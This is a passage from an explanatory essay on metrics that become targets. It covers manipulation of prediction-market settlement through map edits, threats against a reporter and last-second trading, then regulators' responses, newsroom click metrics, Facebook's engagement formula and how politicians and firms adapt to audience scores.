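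Mention markets, where people bet on whether a speaker will say a particular word, are easy to manipulate this way because saying a word takes so little effort. A politician who promises to resign so that a friend's bet pays must give up her job, but a chief executive who promises to say "staking" needs about a second and can work the word in unnoticed. The speaker can also watch the price while talking and see which words would surprise traders most. When the price strongly favors one outcome, a speaker who enjoys surprising people can bring about the other, like a contrarian voter who does the opposite of whatever a forecaster predicts.

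The public also learns little from the price. Vincent argues in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* that markets work by gathering knowledge scattered among many people, and do badly when one or two people hold all of it. In 2005, for example, traders wrongly thought that the White House adviser Karl Rove would probably be indicted and that John Roberts would not be appointed to the Supreme Court. In a mention market, even the speaker may not know the answer until the last minute of the call.

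### The map of Myrnohrad

A speaker can easily settle a bet on whether they will say a particular word. Capturing a town takes an army, so someone who had bet on a town's capture would find it much easier to change the map used to settle the bet.

In November 2025, Polymarket users had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would take Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. Polymarket settled such bets using an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. On November 15, with the Russians still on the outskirts, someone edited the map to show them controlling a key intersection. The market paid out on a Russian capture, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map.

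Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* says that a few people who had bet on the capture stood to make as much as 33,000%. At that return, they had paid about a third of a cent for each $1 contract, and $100 would have become about $33,000. Traders had treated a Russian capture by that night as almost impossible, and those who bet against it lost their money even though it hadn't happened.

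The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (November 17, 2025). It said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began, and that the edit had played no part in its assessments. The statement didn't mention betting, but ISW separately told 404 Media that it strongly disapproved of people using its maps to settle bets on the war and had never consented to it.

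A day later, ISW removed the name of one of its geospatial researchers from its maps and website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher. ISW didn't confirm the firing or any investigation.

This is strong circumstantial evidence of a fraud, but nobody has publicly shown who made the edit, whether that person or an acquaintance had bet on Myrnohrad, or whether money was the motive. Published accounts also disagree about when the edit was made, which matters because an edit made after the payout couldn't have caused it. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the false advance to just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, which was early morning in Washington. ISW dates the edit to the following night.

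Polymarket users also suspect an earlier ISW map, which showed Russian forces holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk shortly before another market closed. Two rival maps showed no such advance. But mapmakers often disagree about a front line, and people who have lost a bet are quick to suspect cheating, so the disagreement proves little without evidence about who was betting.

If the edit was a fraud, it may have harmed ISW's readers more than the bettors. ISW makes its maps for lawmakers, soldiers and journalists, and a map showing a false Russian advance could mislead any of them. The institute gains nothing from the betting, but the betting gives anyone who can edit its maps a financial reason to falsify them.

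### A reporter under pressure

People who can't edit a record themselves may try to persuade or frighten someone who can. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported in a minor item on the newspaper's live blog that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh and hurt nobody. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes the week that followed.

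Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, a missile that Israel intercepted didn't count, even if it landed and caused damage. The Yes side would therefore win if the object at Beit Shemesh was a live warhead, but the No side could still win if it was debris from an interception.

Two men, who gave their names as Aviv and Daniel, emailed Fabian asking him to correct his report to say that only fragments had fallen. Fabian told Aviv that the footage showed a huge explosion, which fragments would not normally cause. A forged screenshot then circulated in which Fabian appeared to tell Daniel that the army had confirmed an interception and that he was fixing the article. Another journalist's acquaintance offered the journalist a share of his winnings if the journalist could persuade Fabian to make the change.

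Late on Saturday night the messages became threats. Someone calling himself Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost the bettors $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much "to finish you". He mentioned Fabian's parents, siblings and neighbourhood, and set one deadline after another. He also accused Fabian, who had only reported on a missile, of manipulating the market.

Fabian went to the police and did not change his report. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he had been frightened enough to consider revising it. Polymarket condemned the threats and later said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

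Fabian's account doesn't show that changing the article would have changed the payout. Under Polymarket's rules, as he quotes them, the payout depended on what the missile did, and other outlets had covered the strike. But the bettors evidently thought his wording could affect the decision, and the false email suggests that some were ready to fabricate evidence.

Few readers would have noticed if Fabian had replaced "missile" with "interceptor debris" in a five-day-old blog post, and he could have called the change an honest correction. He worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings for making such an edit. A reporter who did would be hard to catch, because accounts of a missile strike often change in good faith as more information comes in.

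### Rules for people who keep the record

ProPublica has barred its journalists from trading on prediction markets, and Vincent expects other newsrooms to need policies of their own. A ban removes the temptation to bet on a story before publishing it. It also lets an editor dismiss a reporter for betting without having to prove that the bet influenced an article. But it wouldn't have helped Fabian, who hadn't bet. A newsroom would also need to require reporters to tell an editor about any request connected with a bet, and to have a second person approve changes to a story that bettors care about.

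ISW responded by labeling its map. A note now warns that changes are unfinished while staff are editing, and another appears when the day's version is final. The labels make it easier for an exchange to wait for the final version, but they don't protect against an exchange that pays out on an unfinished map anyway, or a dishonest employee who alters the map just before it is marked final.

The exchanges can restrict who trades. Kalshi bars political staff from betting on their own races and says it has blocked dozens of them. In June 2026 it also began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*. Such a check might have stopped an ISW researcher from betting under his own name on a registered American exchange, but it would not stop a researcher's cousin or someone using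 an anonymous account overseas.

### Changing what settles the bet

An exchange can also make the record harder to change before the bet settles. The best evidence that this works comes from bets that involve no writing. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The price that settles the bet comes from ordinary Bitcoin exchanges. A trader who has bet on a rise can therefore buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push up the price and win the bet.

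After the contract's launch in February 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. The jump was nearly four times as large when the bet was close to even, when a small push is most likely to decide the outcome. Within ten seconds after a close finish, about a quarter of the price move reversed. If traders had been reacting to real news about Bitcoin, the new price should have lasted.

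Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. In those windows, when the late trading ran against a side that had a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 digital wallets, out of about 243,000, that had gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months. They selected these wallets by profit, so some owners may just have been lucky.

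In August 2026, a few weeks after the study drew press coverage, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price. From August 14, the average covered the final 60 seconds. Suppose Bitcoin is $5 above its starting price for the first 50 of those seconds, and a trader who has bet on a fall then pushes it to $1 below for the last ten. The trader would have won under the old rule but loses under the new one, because the average is still $4 above the starting price.

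The last-second trading largely disappeared after the switch. Using the same method on the 79 days before it, Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days after it, those wallets made $8,000. Wallets that had won by luck would also have stopped winning, so the end of the trading bursts is better evidence than the lost profits. Together with the timing of the launch, the end of the bursts makes a convincing case that the old rule had encouraged manipulation and the new one removed most of the reward for it.

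The idea behind the 60-second average can also apply to bets on a town's capture. An exchange could require the map to show the capture on three consecutive days, or two independent maps to agree. Either rule would probably have defeated the Myrnohrad edit, which lasted less than a day. But payment would be slower and disputes more common, since rival maps often differ even when no one has manipulated them. Neither rule would stop Armstrong, because he did say the words and the recording of his call was accurate.

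### What the regulator has done

American law requires a registered exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". A bet on what one person will say next is hard to reconcile with that standard, and the CFTC's November 2026 order against Kalshi's markets on Trump's speeches raised the question of whether such bets meet it.

In June 2026, the CFTC proposed a rule on which contracts are against the public interest. The proposal would replace a flat ban on five kinds of contract with a case-by-case review, according to the law firm Cahill's summary, *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026). In sports, the proposal favoured contracts on combined results, such as a final score, over those that depend on one person's actions. One player can miss a shot on purpose much more easily than a whole team can arrange a score.

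The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, 2026, and it takes effect 60 days after official publication. According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), the agency will first ask whether a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal conduct. If it does, the agency will weigh the contract's benefits, such as hedging, against the risks of manipulation and inside information, and can ban the contract. The agency must begin a review within 10 days of the listing and can take up to 90 days to complete it.

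This has limited reach. A contract on the capture of Myrnohrad plainly involves war, but one on an earnings call doesn't obviously involve anything on the list, so regulators would have to use the older manipulation standard. Five-minute contracts and most bets on a single speech pay out long before a 90-day review ends, so the agency would have to act against the whole series. Polymarket's main platform is outside US jurisdiction in any case.

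Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, wants the CFTC to go further and treat all election betting as contrary to the public interest. That would remove the profit from faking a poll to move a registered market. It wouldn't stop campaigns from sharing fake polls for reasons other than betting, as Bass's campaign did.

Most people caught so far used inside knowledge and published nothing false. Michigan Public lists a special forces soldier who bet on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, as well as Trump's teleprompter operator. Israel has indicted a military reservist and a civilian for betting with classified information before the June 2025 war with Iran. Santos is the exception, because the CFTC's case against him rested partly on misleading posts. The CFTC and the Justice Department didn't respond to NPR's questions about the Median Strategies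 polls, and California's attorney general declined to comment.

Dayen argues that the CFTC is too weak to find such schemes on its own, and that nearly all known cases came from the exchanges' own checks, which could be selective. A new rule may help a little. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that registered exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. Investigators could then look for a pollster's or a mapmaker's name among the winners. They would find it harder to catch a chief executive who tells a friend which word to bet on, because only the friend's name would be on the account.

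## Audience measures as targets for newsrooms and political parties

An editor can raise a click count openly, without inventing a poll or altering a map, by choosing another story or rewriting a headline. The extra readers bring in money. Political parties have a similar reason to watch the likes and comments on their posts, because social media platforms show popular posts to more people.

### What a reader is worth

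WAN-IFRA, a trade association of news publishers, points out that print advertisers used to pay in advance, but a website's advertising income depends directly on its traffic. It quotes a journalist as saying that when visitor numbers were low at the Finnish financial daily *Taloussanomat*, the news desk would run something like "a story about David Beckham's underwear".

Some invented figures show why a publisher that sells subscriptions might choose differently. If advertisers pay $10 per thousand views, a celebrity story with 100,000 views earns $1,000. An investigation of the local police with 8,000 views earns only $80 from advertising, but 20 readers subscribe because of it at $100 a year, which adds $2,000. A screen that ranks stories by views puts the celebrity story far ahead, while one that ranks them by new subscriptions puts the investigation first. Neither ranking shows which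 stories led existing subscribers to stay, although a subscription business depends on renewals.

*Clickbait Crime News* (Ben-Menachem, 2026), based on interviews with 58 crime journalists in 40 American newsrooms, reports that the industry shifted its focus from page views to subscriptions between 2015 and 2020. Editors said that in-depth stories readers couldn't find elsewhere brought in subscribers, but that routine police reports did not. Some newsrooms still track both measures, using page views to judge which stories attract new readers and subscriptions to judge which ones persuade those readers to pay.

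### Whether clicks change coverage

Popular stories tend to get more follow-up articles, but that doesn't show that editors are responding to clicks. A bank collapse would attract readers and prompt more coverage even if no editor saw traffic figures. Sen and Yildirim (2015) therefore looked for something that would change a story's clicks without changing its importance.

A study of a large Indian newspaper's website used rain and power cuts to test whether clicks affect how long a story is covered. Rain keeps people indoors, where more of them read the news online, and power cuts keep people offline. Neither should affect whether a story about a tax bill, for example, deserves a second article. If stories that happen to break on rainy days get longer coverage, the extra clicks are the likely reason.

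Economists call rain an instrument in this kind of study, and the estimate is a ratio:

effect of a click = extra coverage on rainy days ÷ extra clicks on rainy days.

For example, if rain added 350 clicks to a story's first article and 1.5 days to its coverage, 700 clicks would add three days. Pinar Yildirim described an effect of about this size to Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, saying that about 700 additional clicks led to roughly three more days of coverage and three more articles.

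The method fails if rain affects coverage in any other way. A flood might become the main story and push out other stories, or bad weather might keep reporters at their desks with time to write follow-ups. The power cuts provide a partial check, because they lower clicks instead of raising them.

Sen and Yildirim found a significant effect for hard news, such as politics and business, but not for entertainment or sport. Yildirim concluded that readers needn't fear newspapers full of cat pictures. That is reassuring about follow-up articles, but the study took each story's first article as given, so it would miss any influence of past clicks on which subjects editors chose to start covering. Yildirim also worries about minorities, because most clicks come from larger groups, whose concerns may therefore get longer coverage.

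Other studies suggest that clicks influence newsrooms, but unevenly. Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023), in *Metrics in action*, analysed 2.2 million Facebook posts by 29 American news outlets from 2015 to 2019. Audience engagement significantly affected later coverage, but the size of the effect varied widely between outlets and topics. Zamith compared news organisations' homepages with their "most viewed" lists and found that popularity had little effect on which items editors added to the homepage, but more effect on which ones they removed. Editors may therefore more often remove unread stories than look for clickbait.

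### The same screen in different newsrooms

The researcher Caitlin Petre spent months with Chartbeat, a company whose software shows journalists their traffic as it changes, and with two of its customers, Gawker Media and *The New York Times*. Gawker, a network of blogs, displayed its most popular stories on a screen called the Big Board, publicly ranked writers by traffic, and gave bonuses based on its sites' visitor numbers. The *Times* limited reporters' access to its traffic figures, and editors who used them mostly did so to confirm decisions they had already made.

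Gawker's writers found the traffic pressure stressful, but they told Petre that abuse from commenters was often worse. Some looked at their traffic for reassurance that they were good at their jobs, and most didn't feel that the rankings restricted their editorial freedom. Petre's evidence comes from interviews and observation, and she called for other researchers to measure whether the stories themselves changed. The two companies differed in many ways besides their attitude to traffic, so the comparison can't show what caused the contrast between them.

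According to Ben-Menachem's summary, the sociologist Angèle Christin found a similar contrast between newsrooms in New York and Paris. Reporters in the hierarchical New York newsroom dismissed clicks and kept to their editors' standards. In the Paris newsroom, which had a looser division of labour, journalists treated clicks as a rough sign of how much a writer mattered in public debate.

If readers prefer violent stories, as the saying "if it bleeds, it leads" implies, then pursuing clicks should do the most damage in crime reporting. Ben-Menachem's interviews offer some support for this. One newspaper laid off a quarter of its newsroom to make room for audience engagement staff, and tied raises to targets such as three posts a day. After a reporter's video of a dancing police officer went viral in 2014, the paper required its staff to find another dancing officer every year. A police reporter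 elsewhere said her editor had pushed for "awful headlines" that took the humanity out of events.

But most crime reporters hadn't needed to change anything, because their ordinary work already drew enough readers. They still disliked being judged by page views, which they associated with layoffs and low-quality stories. They were much happier with subscription figures, which tended to favour the investigations they were proudest of. One investigative reporter took a new subscription as a sign that people "cared about it enough to pay for it".

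Reporters may understate how much traffic numbers influence their work, because editors sometimes hide that influence from them. An editor with the pseudonym Elizabeth said that her bosses set click goals for her reporters, but that asking a reporter for 200,000 clicks a month would never go well. She looked for assignments that would get clicks and still leave reporters room for what they cared about. A reporter in such a newsroom could truthfully say that she never looks at the traffic, even though it helped determine what she wrote about that week.

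Audience figures also led many newsrooms to stop routinely covering robberies, assaults and nonfatal shootings. One investigative reporter said that four local television stations always reached the scene first, so daily crime stories brought her newspaper neither page views nor subscribers. Ben-Menachem interviewed only journalists at mainstream metropolitan newspapers, and three-quarters of those he approached didn't take part, so the study is better evidence that these changes can happen than of how common they are.

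### What headline tests reward

An editor who follows a story's traffic can't easily tell whether readers came for the subject or the headline. An A/B test can separate the two, and the American website Upworthy ran one for every article, comparing several combinations of headline and image. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results of 32,487 of these tests, run from 2013 to 2015, in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, and researchers have since trained language models on them.

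In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (2025), Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues analysed 43,932 of these headlines, which visitors saw 164 million times. They compared headlines that used negative language, identity language (words that bring a social group to mind), or both. The table converts their percentages into clicks, using as a rough baseline the average click-through rate of 1.39% reported in Digital Content Next's *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023).

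| Headline contains | Increase in click rate | Clicks per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 139 |
| Negative language | 4.3% | 145 |
| Identity language | 5.9% | 147 |
| Both | 9.9% | 153 |

The combined effect is close to 10.2%, the sum of the other two, so the paper calls them additive. Negativity about a group the reader didn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, or about 20 per 10,000 views, compared with only 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group. A writer who simply kept the winning headline from each test would therefore tend to publish more insults aimed at groups the readers didn't belong to, whatever the writer thought of those groups.

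*Negativity drives online news consumption*, an earlier study of the same archive by Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, found that a single negative word in a headline of typical length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. Some of the archive's tests were probably faulty, however. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive*, by Aubin Le Quere, Ebersole and colleagues, reported that 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, may not have assigned headlines at random. The likely cause was a cache, a temporary stored copy of a page. The site probably showed every visitor the same headline until the copy expired, and then showed everyone the next one (Upworthy Research Archive, 2024).

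In those tests, one headline could have won because it ran at a better time of day. That adds noise, but it would exaggerate the effect of negative language only if negative headlines tended to run at better times, and there is no obvious reason they would.

A more serious doubt is that Upworthy's readers may not have been typical. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* analysed more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms. Negative language made no difference on average, but its effect varied greatly between platforms. In five further experiments with 8,369 people, readers looking for credible information saw negative language as an attempt to manipulate them and engaged less, while readers looking for enjoyment could find it more appealing.

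This larger study is a better guide for most newsrooms. It also fits what editors told Ben-Menachem about subscriptions, since people deciding whether to pay for a newspaper are probably looking for credibility. The Upworthy results still matter for sites like Upworthy and for anyone who applies lessons from its archive elsewhere.

### Facebook changes the formula

A newsroom can choose which of its own audience measures to follow, but a social media company decides what its platform rewards, and publishers and parties have to work out what that is. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing of professionally made content.

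Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an investigation for *The Wall Street Journal* based on internal documents, give the point system that Facebook used to measure success:

- A like was worth 1 point.
- An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5.
- A significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30, as was a reply to an event.

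Facebook then multiplied the points according to how closely the people involved were connected. Ignoring that multiplier, suppose a party posts a photograph of a new library and gets 1,000 likes and 20 significant comments, for 1,600 points. Its post attacking a rival gets 200 likes, 100 angry reactions and 150 significant comments, many of them from people arguing with one another, for 5,200 points. The attack scores more than three times as high as the library post with a fifth of the likes.

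Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as good for users' well-being. Internal memos gave another reason, the decline in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. The new formula slowed the fall in comments.

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, and many of the comments criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it. Peretti said that news videos and articles about self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience.

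Political parties gave similar accounts to two Facebook researchers, who wrote them up in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Polish parties described a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack opponents too harshly, but that "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to suit the platform.

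Together, these accounts make a good case that producers were adapting to the formula, but they don't support any particular estimate of how much. They come from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer blaming an algorithm to admitting that it chose to be nasty. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own posts, and Hagey and Horwitz don't mention anyone checking it. But a party gains little by volunteering that it has become more negative, and Facebook's employees had no obvious reason to record complaints that embarrassed the company unless they took them seriously. Publishers and parties in several countries also gave similar accounts.

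The company's own tests provide better evidence of how the formula affected what people saw. One part of the formula promoted posts that the software predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Reducing that part for political and health information cut the spread of false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but wouldn't launch it if it significantly reduced the interaction score. By then, the score had become a target, in the sense of Goodhart's law, for both Facebook and the people posting.

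Facebook's spokesman replied that the ranking change wasn't "the source of the world's divisions", which had been growing for decades. That is true, but the parties had made a narrower complaint, that the change in weights had altered what they posted. If they were right, the change is a striking example of performative power.

### What the American party posts show

Later research on local party organisations in the United States seemed to fit the parties' complaints. A 2022 study in *Research & Politics*, described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, covered posts on Facebook and Twitter from January 2016 to August 2021. Engagement with local Republican pages on Facebook rose sharply in autumn 2018. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to shares of Democratic posts, although the Democrats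 posted more often.

There was no such jump on Twitter, which counts against explanations that would apply equally to both platforms, such as a general rise in Republican enthusiasm before the November 2018 midterm elections. It doesn't rule out a change in who was using Facebook or in how Republican groups organised there. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they couldn't tell what had caused the rise without access to the algorithm. The jump also came several months after Facebook announced its new ranking.

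Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the researchers' suggestion "implausible" and pointed out that the change had reduced the amount of public content in people's feeds, including posts from parties. But one party's posts could still have made up a larger share of the public content that remained.

Even if the algorithm did cause the jump, shares measure only how audiences responded. To show that local parties adapted to the formula, as the Polish party said it had, researchers would need to compare what the parties wrote before and after 2018.

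Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics had risen on Facebook after the change. These figures have the same limitation, because popular articles could have become angrier through Facebook's selection even if publishers were producing the same articles as before.

In 2021 Facebook began testing a formula that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that Facebook's later changes made news less visible. What a party had learned about writing for the 2018 formula would have been out of date within a few years.

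### What politicians learn from likes

Politicians can adapt to their audience by repeating what did well last time, without knowing anything about a platform's formula. In *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback*, Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens modelled this as reinforcement learning, in which rewarded actions become more frequent, using 1.5 million tweets that Spanish members of parliament wrote over three years. Women received more likes and retweets than men for posting about gender issues, and politicians gave more attention to issues that got a better response. Two politicians who started with the same interests could end up with different specialities because their followers responded well to different posts.

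Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, examined the tone of more than 1.5 million tweets from British, Spanish and Greek members of parliament in 2021. Engagement with positive and negative messages influenced the sentiment of the politicians' next messages. Opposition members responded more to engagement with negative posts, and government members to engagement with positive ones. But a simple model of past engagement and later tone can't fully show whether politicians are learning from engagement or responding to events. For example, a scandal gives the opposition a large audience for its first attack and also a good reason to attack again.

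In the United States, members of Congress became more partisan and negative between 2009 and 2022 as they used social media more, according to *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025). Partisan and negative posts got more engagement than posts about, for example, help for constituents, in some cases over twice the expected number of retweets or shares. An earlier version of *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* calls the result a "social media feedback mirage", because other research finds that constituents dislike this kind of language. A senator who treated retweets as a measure of public opinion would therefore misjudge what constituents want. But American politics became more partisan for many reasons in those years, so partisanship and social media use could have risen together without one causing the other.

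Likes don't always push politicians toward hostility. *From Attention to Dialogue* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 1.17 million tweets by American state legislators from 2020 and 2021, about 82,000 of which replied to, mentioned or retweeted someone from the other party. After a cross-party post did unusually well for a legislator, Republicans mentioned the other party 2.2% more often in the following weeks and Democrats 1.3% more often. They also gave reasons and expressed positive emotion slightly more, by about 1% on most measures.

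Rudeness raised engagement with Republicans' replies to the other side by 18%, but lowered engagement with both parties' own posts that mentioned an opponent. Biswas and Lin describe the overall pattern as encouraging for democratic debate. The shifts are too small to support strong conclusions, and they are associations, so the same news could have produced both the popular post and the later ones.

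The best evidence that engagement causes people to post comes from an experiment on ordinary users. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms*, used data on 4.9 million users from an experiment in which Twitter promoted some posts by randomly chosen users for two weeks. One additional like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks, and the most responsive 1% to spend more than two additional minutes. Users also wrote more tweets.

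The experiment measured only the number of tweets, so it can't show whether people changed what they wrote to get more engagement. But the mix of content on a platform could change even if nobody wrote differently. If the people whose posting increases most in response to engagement also write angrier posts, encouraging everyone equally will increase the share of angry posts.

### A model of clickbait and quality

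A creator who wants engagement doesn't have to choose between good work and cheap tricks, since one article can contain both. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, built a model of how creators would combine them when competing for a platform's recommendation. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, *q*, and an amount of gaming, *g*. Gaming is anything that raises engagement but makes the content worse for the reader, such as a sensational headline. In the simplest version:

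- The reader's benefit is *q* − *g*/*t* + *α*, where *t* is the reader's tolerance for gaming and *α* is the benefit of a post that took no effort.
- The engagement score is *q* + *g*.
- The creator's cost is *q* + *γg*, where *γ* is at least 0 and less than 1. Gaming is therefore a cheaper way to raise the score than quality.

The platform shows the reader the post with the highest engagement score, leaving out any post whose benefit to the reader is below zero, because the reader would ignore it. Being shown is worth 1 to the creator, so

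payoff = probability of being shown − cost.

Suppose there are two creators, with *t* = 1 and *α* = 0. The reader accepts a post only if its quality *q* is at least as large as its gaming *g*. Gaming costs less than quality, so the cheapest way to reach any score is to game as much as the reader will accept, which is *g* = *q*. A post of quality *q* then costs (1 + *γ*)*q*.

If both creators always made the same post, either could win every reader by adding slightly more of each ingredient, until the cost outweighed the gain. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, they therefore choose at random, with every level of quality from 0 to 1/(1 + *γ*) equally likely. A creator who picks *q* beats the other with probability (1 + *γ*)*q*, which equals the cost. Every choice in the range thus has an expected payoff of zero, and no choice outside it does better.

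Quality (*q*) and gaming (*g*) rise together because *g* = *q*. Readers will put up with a lurid headline only if the article is good enough to make up for it. A creator who has invested in a good article can therefore use a more lurid headline than a rival with a poor one, and will lose readers to other creators if they don't.

The reader sees the better of the two posts. Its quality averages 2/(3(1 + *γ*)), which is two-thirds of the maximum. The table shows what happens as gaming becomes harder.

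| Cost of gaming (*γ*) | Highest quality anyone makes | Average quality the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Making gaming harder lowers quality. Creators compete until the effort they put in equals, on average, what they expect to win. To stay competitive, they must match each unit of quality with a unit of gaming, so when gaming takes more effort, they have less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them.

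This advice depends on gaming taking less effort than quality. If *γ* rises above 1 in the same example, creators stop gaming, and the average quality the reader sees returns to 0.67. A platform that made clickbait slightly harder would do worse than one that did nothing, but making it hard enough that creators gained nothing from it would eliminate clickbait without lowering quality.

Higher quality doesn't make the reader better off in this example either, because *g* = *q* and gaming cancels the benefit in every row. If *α* is 0.5 and gaming is free, creators use up that benefit too, and the reader gets nothing. If the platform picked posts at random, nobody would make any effort, and the reader would get 0.5.

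Results can be even worse when readers differ in their tolerance for gaming. Each creator may then target a single group, and nobody has much reason to invest in quality for a small share of the audience. Immorlica and colleagues show that with ten sufficiently different groups, average quality can be 0.1 or less, compared with 0.67 if the platform ranked posts by quality. Total engagement can also be lower than under a quality ranking, so even a platform that cared only about engagement might do better by ranking on quality, if it could find a usable measure of it.

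Immorlica and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions, that quality and gaming rise together, on a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured gaming by the apparent anger of the tweet's author and quality by the number of likes. The two had a weak positive correlation, 0.13 in the feed that Twitter ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor support for the model, and since likes are themselves a form of engagement, the correlation may only mean that angry tweets get more engagement.

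The model also assumes that annoyed readers leave. BuzzFeed's post about white people did well partly because annoyed readers stayed to argue, and each significant comment added as much to the post's Facebook score as 30 likes. Where outrage counts as engagement, a creator may not need to offer any quality to get engagement. The model probably fits a newspaper trying to keep its readers better than a party attacking its opponents.

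### When the numbers correct the editor

Defenders of audience metrics argue that editors used to decide among themselves what was important, and that traffic figures give readers a say. Petre describes this argument as one side of a long dispute in journalism, and some good evidence supports it. Sen and Yildirim found that clicks extended coverage of politics and business, and Ben-Menachem's interviews include several editors whom the numbers proved wrong.

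One of them ordered a follow-up on a girl killed by her father only because so many people had read the first story. She said her newsroom "never would have turned up what we found" otherwise. A criminal justice reporter's editors had avoided stories that might seem sympathetic to prisoners, but became more open to them after stories critical of the justice system drew many readers. In another city, traffic figures showed strong interest in car thefts, which led to a popular story that found most of the stolen cars were Kias and Hyundais.

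In these cases, the count was direct evidence that editors had underestimated how much readers wanted a subject. A low count is harder to interpret. Stories about jail conditions usually get few readers, and some editors publish them anyway because nobody else will. They can do this when the rest of their desk's work is popular. Two reporters thought unpopular subjects should be covered differently rather than dropped. One argued that most prison stories are simply dull, and pointed to one about officials strip-searching grandmothers, which went viral. The other wanted to replace long articles on the city budget with attractive graphics.

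Another newsroom did drop a subject. Its court reporter's two stories a week drew about 1,500 views in total, which the editor (pseudonym Anthony) said was "not sustainable for that position". The newsroom moved the reporter to a grant-funded beat. The views were a fair measure of how many people wanted to read about jury selection, but they couldn't measure what the public lost when nobody from the newspaper was in court. Judges and prosecutors may behave better with a reporter in the room, even if only 200 people read the article. Anthony blamed the reporter's practice of covering the courts in one small update after another, and said he would like to try the beat again "in a different way".

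## Company statements written for sentiment-scoring software

A company that knows which words a sentiment program counts can score its own earnings report before publishing it and reword the text until the score improves. Because this part of its audience is software that follows a rule, the company can adapt to it without guessing how people will react. A newsroom, by contrast, has to show readers a headline before it learns how many will click.

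*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found signs that companies adapt to sentiment-scoring software. Companies whose reports attract more machine readers, meaning software that collects and analyses the text, cut back on wording that the software scores as negative.

### Why investors use the software

American public companies file quarterly reports and a longer annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. They also hold earnings calls, on which managers read prepared remarks and answer analysts' questions. A fund that follows thousands of companies can't read all this in time to trade on it. Cao and colleagues cite research showing that annual reports grew about fivefold in length between 2005 and 2017.

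Machines downloaded annual and quarterly reports from the SEC's website about 361,000 times in 2003 and 165 million times in 2016, when they accounted for 78% of all downloads. The heaviest users among investment firms were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade by mathematical rules.

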